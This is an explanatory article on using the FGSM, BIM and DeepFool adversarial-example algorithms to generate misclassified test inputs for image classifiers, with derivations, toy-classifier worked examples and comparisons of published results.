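# FGSM, BIM and DeepFool as generators of misclassified test inputs

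## Misclassified test inputs and the terms used to describe them

FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are three algorithms that make small changes to an input, usually an image, so that a trained classifier assigns it to the wrong class. A classifier here is a neural network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "coat" or "sandal". The algorithms come from research on adversarial examples, the security field's name for inputs that someone has altered on purpose to mislead a model. Software testers have adopted them because they need many inputs that a model gets wrong, along with the right answer for each.

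In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes all the input values together in a single step. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced that step with a series of smaller ones and named the result the basic iterative method (BIM). In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

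FGSM, BIM and DeepFool sometimes fail to cause a misclassification, which makes the security vocabulary awkward for testing. Kurakin and colleagues, for instance, call every image their methods produce "adversarial", including those the model still classifies correctly, which a tester cannot count as errors. A more useful term for testing is *misclassified test input*, meaning an input whose true label the tester knows and which the model under test gets wrong. An attack's *seed input* is the correctly classified input it starts from.

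### Why testers make errors instead of collecting them

An accurate model leaves few misclassified test inputs to collect. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a ResNet20, a fairly small image network, that correctly classifies 92.47% of the Fashion-MNIST test set. This set contains 10,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, so the model makes 753 errors. Ten categories allow 90 different confusions of one category with another, which leaves about eight examples of each on average. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a LeNet-5 network with 99.18% accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which means only 82 errors in 10,000 test images.

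Gathering more images is easy in many domains, but somebody has to label them before errors can be told from correct answers. If the new images resemble the old ones, a tester who picks images to label at random needs about 13 labels to find each error with the ResNet20 and about 122 with the LeNet-5. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a cost-benefit problem in which a label costs *c*, an error is worth *v*, and labelling should stop once the estimated rate of finding errors drops below *c/v*. By that rule, random labelling for the ResNet20 is worthwhile only if an error is worth more than the cost of about 13 labels.

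Labelling can also take a lot of work. Li and colleagues note that several annotators usually have to check each other's labels, and that medical images need specialists. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019) report in *DeepGini* that building ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years.

An attack gets around the labelling. Software engineers speak of an *oracle*, meaning whatever supplies the correct output for a test, and Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, spell out how the usual attack-based methods find one. Write $O(x)$ for the true label of an input $x$. The tester begins with a labelled image $x$, adds a change $\delta$ whose size stays under some limit, and assumes that

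$$O(x+\delta) = O(x).$$

If the model's answer on $x+\delta$ differs from $O(x)$, the tester has a failing test without needing a new label. The idea is about as old as the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues described training on such inputs as replacing the human annotator with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that closeness is used as a proxy because asking people to label images is expensive, and adds that the right distance limit depends on the problem. The method assumes that $O(x+\delta)=O(x)$. The attack does not check this, and testers rely on small changes to keep it true.

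Another attraction is that the tester can choose roughly how many errors to have. This matters most when evaluating a tool meant to find errors, such as a test prioritizer (a method that orders unlabelled inputs so that likely errors are labelled first). In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), FGSM reduced one model's accuracy to 58.17%. The researchers tuned the attack settings by hand, over several rounds, for each of eight combinations of model, dataset and attack, because a set in which nearly everything is wrong is of little use for measuring how well a tool picks out the errors. That is sensible, but it means the error rate in such a test set is a design decision and doesn't measure how often the model fails.

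### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class. These raw scores are the *logits*, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ it computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}.$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that researchers treat $p_i$ as the probability that the input belongs to class $i$. This is a convention, and softmax returns numbers of this form for any input, including one that belongs to none of the classes. The *confidence* of a prediction is the $p_i$ of the predicted class, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

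A model with three classes, coat, shirt and pullover, might produce logits of 3, 1 and 0 for an image. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the model predicts "coat" with confidence 0.844. The confidence is the same whether the image shows a coat and the prediction is correct, or it shows a shirt and the prediction is an error. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

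Many testing tools depend on models having low confidence in their errors. Feng and colleagues reason that a model with the output (0.5, 0.5) is more likely to be wrong than one with (0.9, 0.1). Liu and colleagues object that networks can be "confidently wrong", in which case these tools will rank the error late. The model's confidence in an error therefore matters as much to a tester as the error itself.

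The *margin* is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. In the example, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 if the picture shows a coat and 1 − 3 = −2 if it shows a shirt. It is positive for a correct answer and negative for an error. Liu and colleagues use the same word for the gap between the two highest *probabilities*, which can be computed without the true label and is never negative.

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. The model predicts different classes on either side of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) defines an adversarial image by the change that moves it across this boundary. Confidence on the boundary is at most 0.5, because the two highest probabilities are equal and cannot add up to more than 1. It can be lower when there are more than two classes, because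 the others also have some probability.

### Gradients and the size of a change

To move an input towards the boundary, an attack needs to know which changes hurt. It gets this from the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. For a softmax classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Kurakin and colleagues write as the negative logarithm of the true class's probability,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

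where $y$ is the true class. The image above has a loss of 0.17 if it shows a coat and 2.17 if it shows a shirt.

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value. The result is the *gradient of the loss with respect to the input*, written $\nabla_x J$, a list with one number per input value. A positive number for a pixel means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss, and a large positive number means that the loss would rise quickly. Computing the gradient takes little computation but requires access to the model's weights. Carlini and Wagner have to argue that an attacker might plausibly have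 this access, while a tester examining an in-house model already has it.

The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the input where the attack computed it. Further away, the loss may curve, and the direction that increased it most at the start may no longer do so.

The size of the change also needs a measure. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the changed input and its seed, and $\delta_i$ for the change to a single input value. Two measures matter for these attacks:

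$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. FGSM and BIM keep it within a limit called the *budget*, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), so all pixels may change at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. The L2 norm on the right is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, which DeepFool tries to keep small.

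The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. A Fashion-MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. If only one pixel changes, by 0.5, both norms are 0.5. The second change is therefore five times as large as the first in the L-infinity norm but less than a fifth as large in the L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner do not say which norm is best, and they remark that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

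Budgets also depend on the pixel scale, which confuses people when they compare papers. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of 16 or less in most of their ImageNet experiments, with pixels from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, 16 is about 0.063, or about a quarter of the MNIST budget.

### The seed rule

An attack should start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, and its *success rate* should be a share of those inputs alone:

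$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{correctly classified seeds that the attack turns into errors}}{\text{all correctly classified seeds}}.$$

Counting every misclassified input as a success would credit an attack with errors the model already made. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. If a tester counted all errors as successes, an attack that left the Fashion-MNIST images unchanged would score 7.53% against the ResNet20. For this reason, the definition in *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through audio, excludes inputs that the model already misclassified. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) likewise computes success over the images that the model classified correctly beforehand.

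If an attack makes the ResNet20 misclassify half of the 9,247 images it had classified correctly and leaves the other 753 unchanged, the success rate is 50%, but the model's error rate on the whole set is 53.8%. This gap is larger for weaker models. Success rates for two models are also measured on different seeds, because each model classifies different images correctly.

The rule also matters for DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define its goal as changing the model's predicted class, regardless of the true label. If the model already misclassifies a coat as a shirt, DeepFool will alter the image to change that prediction. The new prediction may well be "coat", which would leave the tester with one fewer error.

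Published test sets sometimes include attacked images that the model already misclassified before the attack. Li and colleagues applied one of five attacks, including FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, to each image in the original test set, then mixed randomly chosen attacked and untouched images in equal parts. Their model for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) is 80.30% accurate, so it misclassified about a fifth of the images before they were attacked. This may do little harm when the mixed set is used to rank prioritizers, but it means that the errors among the attacked images can't all be attributed to the attacks.

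### A toy classifier

A real image model has too many inputs to follow by hand. The toy classifier below has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes, A and B. Its margin for class A is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 4 - 8x_1 - 4x_2 + 6x_2^2.$$

The seed is the point (0, 0), and its true class is A. By the label assumption, every changed version of the seed also belongs to class A. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ applied to the margin. At the seed the margin is 4, so the model correctly predicts A with confidence $\sigma(4) = 0.982$.

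Where $g$ is negative, the model wrongly predicts B with confidence $\sigma(-g)$. At a margin of −1, this confidence is 0.731. At −4 it is 0.982, as high as the model's confidence in the correct class at the seed.

The loss for class A is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, and its gradient at the seed is (0.144, 0.072). Raising either input a little raises the loss, and $x_1$ has twice the effect of $x_2$.

The squared term makes the boundary a curve, $x_1 = 0.5 - 0.5x_2 + 0.75x_2^2$, and makes the gradient at the seed a partly unreliable guide to how the margin changes. Raising $x_2$ lowers the margin until $x_2$ reaches 1/3, then raises it again. With $x_1$ held at 0, the margin never falls below 3.33, so changing $x_2$ alone cannot produce an error.

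## FGSM: one step of fixed size

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the seed, and then changes every input value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The tester picks the amount in advance. FGSM doesn't check whether the model's answer has changed, and often it hasn't.

### Deriving the step

Near the seed, the loss is roughly linear in the change $\delta$. If $d_i$ is the gradient's entry for input value $i$, then

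$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + d_1\delta_1 + d_2\delta_2 + \dots + d_n\delta_n.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues choose the $\delta$ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible while no input value changes by more than the budget $\epsilon$. Each $\delta_i$ appears in a single term and has its own limit, so its best value doesn't depend on the others. If $d_i$ is positive, the best $\delta_i$ is $+\epsilon$. If $d_i$ is negative, it is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term adds $\epsilon|d_i|$ to the loss. As one formula, the changed input is

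$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

where sign replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros alone.

FGSM ignores the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as the most influential one. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 images, and it changed an average of 3,071.9 of the 3,072 values in each image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Under a limit on the L2 norm, the step would instead be proportional to the gradient, with large changes only where the gradient is large.

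### How small changes add up

A linear model shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is $g(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$. The gradient of the loss is then a negative multiple of the weights, so FGSM changes each input value by $-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$ and the margin falls by

$$\epsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon\|w\|_1 = \epsilon m n.$$

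Here $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and $m$ is their mean. The result is exact because a linear margin has the same gradient everywhere. No other change within the budget lowers the margin further.

Suppose a model has a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and takes colour images with 3,072 input values. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing one input value shifts the score by only about 0.003 on average, but changing all of them shifts it by 0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. A seed with a margin of 4 would end up at −5.6, and the model would predict the wrong class with confidence 0.996. A budget of only 0.013, just over three of the 255 brightness levels, would have been enough to reach the boundary.

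FGSM shifts the score so much mainly because it chooses the sign of each change to match the gradient. If every value instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, and all the weights had absolute value 0.1, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.17, some 55 times less than with FGSM.

For a given $\epsilon$ and mean weight, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because researchers design them to behave almost linearly to make them easier to train.

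The growth depends on the mean weight staying the same as inputs are added, so a high pixel count alone doesn't make a model easy to attack. Copying each pixel of an image into a 2 × 2 block gives a linear model four times as many inputs, but the model can produce the same score with a quarter of the original weight on each copy. FGSM then shifts the score no more than before.

### The procedure

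For one seed and one budget, with pixels from 0 to 1, a tester would:

1. Run the model on the seed (the forward pass), confirm that the prediction is correct, and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation (the backward pass) to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Take the sign of each gradient entry, multiply it by $\epsilon$ and add the result to the seed.
4. Clip the result to valid pixel values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
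5. Run the model on the changed image and keep it as a misclassified test input if the prediction is now wrong.

Making the image takes one forward and one backward pass. A second forward pass only checks whether the model misclassifies the image. The gradient doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, so the tester can try other values of $\epsilon$ on the same seed with one more forward pass each.

Clipping can only shrink a change, so the image stays within the budget, but the attack may get weaker. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, and clipping cancels any step that would darken them. This is probably why FGSM changed only 476 of the 784 values on average when Korotkova and Katrutsa applied it to MNIST.

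Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits*, warn that the attack must also reproduce the model's preprocessing, such as resizing or rescaling the pixels, or the gradient will be wrong. Some published budgets are also hard to believe. Readers can check them against the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image distortion that many papers report. For pixels from 0 to 1, PSNR equals $-20\log_{10}$ of the root-mean-square change, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 can't give less than 20 decibels. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this budget and report 22.27 decibels on MNIST, which is consistent with that limit. On Fashion-MNIST they report 4.28, which would mean a root-mean-square change of about 0.61. Either the budget or the PSNR must be wrong, so it is unclear how strong an attack cut their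 model's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 19%.

### True label, predicted label and label leaking

The loss in the FGSM formula needs a label $y$, and the tester can supply either the true class or the class that the model predicts. The choice matters only for seeds that the model already misclassifies, since the two classes are otherwise the same. For a misclassified seed, using the true label pushes the image further from the right answer, while using the predicted label pushes it away from the model's wrong answer and may correct the error.

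Using the true label in FGSM can give misleading results, although it seems the better choice for anyone who wants errors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, an image network, on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and versions attacked with FGSM. The trained model correctly classified 76.6% of ordinary test photographs and 88.7% of photographs attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the attack reduced errors.

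They call this *label leaking*. FGSM makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label, so a model trained on many such changes can learn to infer the label from the change. They define a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't need the true label, and with iterative attacks, whose output they presume is too varied for the model to recognise. They recommend against evaluating robustness with FGSM based on the true label, and suggest using the predicted label instead.

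Label leaking went unnoticed for a while. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an MNIST model that Goodfellow's group had trained on FGSM images, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the errors that the attack caused.

The seed rule removes part of the problem for testers. For accuracy to rise from 76.6% to 88.7%, at least 12.1% of all the images must have gone from wrong to right. That is over half of the model's original errors, and none of those images would qualify as seeds. When the comparison is with FGSM using the predicted label, a correctly classified seed can't leak its label, because its predicted and true labels are the same and both versions of FGSM produce the same image.

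Even with the seed rule, FGSM isn't a fair test of a model trained this way. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy even when the attack had no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks. At some small budgets, moving along the gradient lowered the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the related explanation that this kind of training can produce a model whose loss a linear function no longer approximates well. FGSM relies on that approximation, so it may find few errors in such a model even when there are many nearby.

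### FGSM on the toy classifier

The toy classifier's margin is $4 - 8x_1 - 4x_2 + 6x_2^2$, and the seed is (0, 0). Both gradient entries are positive there, so FGSM raises both inputs by $\epsilon$ and lands on the point $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, where the margin is

$$4 - 12\epsilon + 6\epsilon^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ the margin is −2, and the model predicts the wrong class with confidence 0.88. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the margin is −0.5 and the confidence is 0.62. The smallest budget that flips the label is about 0.423. A linear estimate from the margin's gradient at the seed gives 1/3, but at that budget the margin is still 0.67, because the squared term partly offsets the effect of raising $x_2$.

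The margin along this line is lowest at $\epsilon = 1$ and then rises again. The model predicts the correct class again once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.577. So only a range of budgets causes misclassification here, and a tester can overshoot it by raising $\epsilon$ too far.

Changing the coefficient from 6 to 12 doesn't change the gradient at the seed, because the squared term has zero slope there, so FGSM takes the same step. The margin along the step becomes $4 - 12\epsilon + 12\epsilon^2$. Its lowest value is 1, at $\epsilon = 0.5$, so FGSM fails at every budget. The model still has errors close by. Raising $x_1$ alone to 0.6 gives a margin of −0.8, but FGSM can't produce that point because it always moves $x_2$ as far as $x_1$.

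Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a similar failure with real networks. On some datasets, FGSM can't make the model misclassify every sample, even with a very large $\epsilon$. They had no general rule for choosing $\epsilon$, so they used the smallest value at which the model misclassified 90% of the data. They attribute the method's coarse results to its "unique gradient step", and the toy classifier shows one way a single step can fail.

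Clipping also limits how much FGSM can change an image. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes fully black or fully white, and raising $\epsilon$ further changes nothing. Very little of the seed is left by then, so there is no good reason to keep its label, and any errors FGSM gains at such large $\epsilon$ are useless to a tester.

The ceiling can appear at much smaller budgets. Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed at about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. They also tried a one-step variant that moves towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An ordinarily trained Inception v3 classified 27.2% of the resulting images correctly at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at a budget of 16, a slight rise like the one in the toy classifier.

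*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps, usually from a random starting point. The two attacks made similar changes at small budgets. As the budget grew, FGSM's changes diverged in direction from PGD's and were weaker. The experiments used models fine-tuned on attacked images, so they provide limited evidence about ordinary models, but the pattern is what one would expect if the linear approximation gets worse with distance.

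### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this model because the model is linear. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits at the same budget, a softmax classifier (the linear model for more than two classes) had an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a neural network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified fewer of the attacked images (89.4%) but with a much higher average confidence (97.6%).

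A quarter of the pixel range is a large change by later standards. It is defensible on MNIST because nearly all pixels are either ink or no ink, and the paper reports that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the altered digits keep their original labels, though a change of this size would be much harder to justify for photographs.

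On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at a budget of 0.1 and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the incorrect labels. These figures are hard to compare with the MNIST results for two reasons. The budget applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the ordinary pixel range. The 96.6% may also be a total over all the wrong classes, in which case the confidence in the predicted class would be somewhat lower.

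These figures date from 2014 and describe models that are now obsolete, but they show that a single gradient was enough to produce many errors, often with high confidence.

### Success rates on newer networks

Korotkova and Katrutsa used FGSM as a reference method in their comparison of attacks. They attacked ResNet-56, an older convolutional network, and their strongest model, a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They report accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which is enough to put limits on the success rate. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM lowered the ViT's accuracy from 97.28% to 22.58%. That drop of 74.70 percentage points means that at least 76.8% of the correctly classified seeds became errors. The success rate could be as high as 79.6% if FGSM also corrected every image that the ViT originally got wrong.

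| Budget | ViT accuracy | ViT success rate, at least | ResNet-56 accuracy | ResNet-56 success rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.28% | – | 94.37% | – |
| 8/255 | 22.58% | 76.8% | 50.72% | 46.3% |
| 16/255 | 15.98% | 83.6% | 41.54% | 56.0% |
| 32/255 | 13.24% | 86.4% | 32.60% | 65.5% |
| 64/255 | 12.67% | 87.0% | 20.90% | 77.9% |

The ViT is more accurate than the ResNet on ordinary images, yet FGSM produces far more errors in it at the smallest budget. Part of the reason may be that the ViT took CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. FGSM therefore changed 150,528 values per image and could add detail finer than an original pixel, which wasn't possible with the ResNet. The ViT's results also level off, and the last doubling of the budget gained less than one percentage point. The linear model in the same study shows no plateau. Its accuracy on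 MNIST fell from 92.68% to 0.44% at a budget of 0.1, and to zero at 0.5.

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer. At a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.12% to 22.67%, so the attack's success rate was at least 76.9%. The reported PSNR is consistent with this budget. For ImageNet, however, the paper lists a PSNR of about 14 decibels at a budget of 0.01, which should give at least 40.

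A tester cannot infer from any of this what success rate to expect on an arbitrary model. Zarras and colleagues applied FGSM with a budget of 0.2 to five networks on MNIST. A simple convolutional network lost 84 percentage points of accuracy, while the deeper VGG11 lost 4. They credit VGG11's depth, but on Fashion-MNIST the same architecture lost 60 points, more than the 43 lost by the much shallower LeNet. Their MobileNetV2 lost only 3 points on CIFAR-10, but this is little evidence of robustness because its accuracy before the attack was 18%.

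## BIM: many small steps within a fixed limit

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole change, although the gradient may point in a different direction once the image has changed that much. BIM takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. As in FGSM, no input value ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its value in the seed.

### The update rule

Write $x_N$ for the image after $N$ steps, with $x_0$ as the seed $x$. Kurakin and colleagues define the next image as

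$$x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y))\}.$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the amount by which each input value moves in one iteration. The clipping function handles one pixel at a time. If a pixel has the value $s$ in the seed and the step has taken it to $v$, on a scale from 0 to 255, then

$$\text{Clip}(v) = \min\{255,\; s+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; s-\epsilon,\; v\}\}.$$

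With a budget of 16 and a step size of 1, a pixel with a seed value of 10 can go up to 26 but only down to 0, since it can't be darker than black. Suppose earlier iterations have brought it to 20. The tester runs the model on the current image, then runs backpropagation to get the gradient. If the gradient entry for this pixel is positive, the pixel moves to 21, and if it is negative, the pixel moves to 19. If the pixel were already at 26, a positive entry would move it to 27 and clipping would put it back to 26. Every other pixel with a nonzero gradient entry also takes a step in the same iteration, and the next iteration starts with a new run of the model.

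The clipping limits are always relative to the seed. If they were relative to the previous image, the steps could add up to a change of any size.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives "iterative FGSM" and "I-FGSM" as other names for BIM and requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\epsilon$, but *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) prints the rule with $\epsilon$ itself as the step size. The first step is then identical to FGSM, and a pixel whose gradient entry later changes sign jumps back to its seed value.

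### Step size and number of iterations

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. They set the number of iterations to

$$\min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\epsilon).$$

This gives 5 iterations for a budget of 4 and 10 for a budget of 8. At a budget of 16, both expressions give 20. Above that, the first expression applies, so a budget of 32 gets 36 iterations. The rule is a heuristic meant to let pixels reach the limit while keeping the computation for the experiments manageable.

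A pixel needs $\epsilon$ steps of size 1 to reach its limit, so the rule leaves a few spare steps. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two of them, because another step has to undo it. With 20 iterations and a budget of 16, a pixel can take two wrong steps and still reach the limit. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks, gives sample settings of a 4/255 budget, a 1/255 step size and 4 iterations. These settings leave no spare steps, so a pixel that moves the wrong way once ends at most 2/255 from its seed value. Two BIM test sets with the same budget can therefore differ in strength, so a tester should report the budget, step size and number of iterations.

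The computation BIM requires grows with the number of iterations. With a perturbation limit of 16, BIM with Kurakin's settings computes 20 gradients per image, while FGSM computes one. For the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, BIM therefore computes one million gradients.

### Why BIM gains nothing on a linear model

If a model has two classes and a linear margin, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so every BIM step moves a given pixel in the same direction. After $N$ steps, a pixel with a nonzero weight has moved by $N\alpha$ or $\epsilon$, whichever is smaller. Once $N\alpha$ reaches $\epsilon$, BIM is at the same point that FGSM reaches in one step, and clipping cancels any further movement. Limiting pixels to the valid range affects both attacks in the same way.

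If BIM takes enough steps and still ends at a different image from FGSM, the gradient must have changed sign for at least one input value, which requires curvature in the loss. With more than two classes, the loss can curve enough for this even when the logits are linear, because the gradient combines the effects of the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, and those probabilities change as the image changes.

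### BIM on the toy classifier

The toy classifier's margin is $4 - 8x_1 - 4x_2 + 6x_2^2$. BIM raises $x_1$ at every step, because that always lowers the margin. It raises $x_2$ while $x_2$ is below 1/3 and lowers it when $x_2$ is above 1/3. With a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.25, the limit is four steps away, and Kurakin's rule gives five iterations.

| Step | Point | Margin | Predicted class | Confidence |
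|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0, 0) | 4 | A (correct) | 0.98 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 1.375 | A (correct) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | B (wrong) | 0.62 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | −2.625 | B (wrong) | 0.93 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −4.5 | B (wrong) | 0.99 |
| 5 | (1, 0.25) | −4.625 | B (wrong) | 0.99 |

The first two steps follow the same diagonal as FGSM. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient entry for $x_2$ has changed sign, so BIM reverses direction on $x_2$, while FGSM would continue to (1, 1). The fifth step would take $x_1$ to 1.25, but clipping keeps it at 1. Further iterations would only move $x_2$ back and forth between 0.5 and 0.25. BIM gets very close to the lowest margin within the budget, about −4.667, while FGSM ends at −2.

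With a budget of 2, only BIM produces a misclassified input. FGSM lands on (2, 2), where the margin for the correct class is back up to 4, the same as at the seed. BIM takes ten steps of 0.25 and ends at (2, 0.5), where the margin is −12.5.

With the squared term's coefficient raised from 6 to 12, FGSM fails at every budget, but BIM succeeds with a budget of 1. It steps through (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), where the margins are 1.75, 0, −2.25, −4 and −4.25. The model misclassifies the last point with a confidence of 0.99.

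If the step size equals the budget in this steeper version, BIM jumps between (1, 1), where the margin is 4, and (1, 0), where it is −4. It ends on an error after an even number of iterations and on a correct answer after an odd number.

### Stopping early or running to the end

In the table above, the model makes its first error at step 2, and the tester has to decide whether to continue. Early-stopped BIM halts there and returns (0.5, 0.5), with 0.62 confidence in the wrong class. Full-budget BIM runs all five iterations and returns (1, 0.25), with 0.99 confidence. Both use the same seed, budget and step size.

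In *Gradient Similarity*, a study of how to detect attacked inputs, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) call the early-stopped version BIM-A and the full-budget version BIM-B. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same names. Many papers write "BIM" without specifying the version. Kurakin's rule fixes the number of iterations in advance, so the original method is full-budget BIM. The formula in *Torchattacks* has no stopping test either, and Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both generated their BIM images with that library.

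Stopping early needs hardly any extra computation, because each iteration already runs the model on the current image. If the tester attacks images in batches, each image needs its own stopping test. Otherwise, BIM will keep changing images that are already misclassified until the last one in the batch is done.

Early-stopped BIM can overshoot the boundary by at most its last step, but that step may be large. In the toy classifier with the coefficient of 12, step 2 lands exactly on the boundary, and step 3 produces the first clear error, with a confidence of 0.90. A smaller step size would have stopped the attack closer to the boundary but would have needed more iterations.

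Dhaliwal and Shintre ran FGSM and both versions of BIM on small convolutional networks. They used a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR2, their name for a set of images from two CIFAR-10 classes. They ran BIM for up to 10 iterations.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy left | MNIST mean L2 size | CIFAR2 accuracy left | CIFAR2 mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.0% | 5.74 | 0% | 5.43 |
| Early-stopped BIM | 0.5% | 2.49 | 0% | 1.32 |
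| Full-budget BIM | 0.5% | 4.62 | 0% | 4.42 |

The L2 sizes are averages over the misclassified inputs. On MNIST, both versions of BIM caused more errors than FGSM with smaller changes. On CIFAR2, each of the three attacks made the model misclassify every input, but early-stopped BIM's changes were less than a third as large as full-budget BIM's. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR2 image had ended at the limit, the L2 size would have been 5.54. Full-budget BIM averaged 4.42, so the final change to many values was smaller than the limit.

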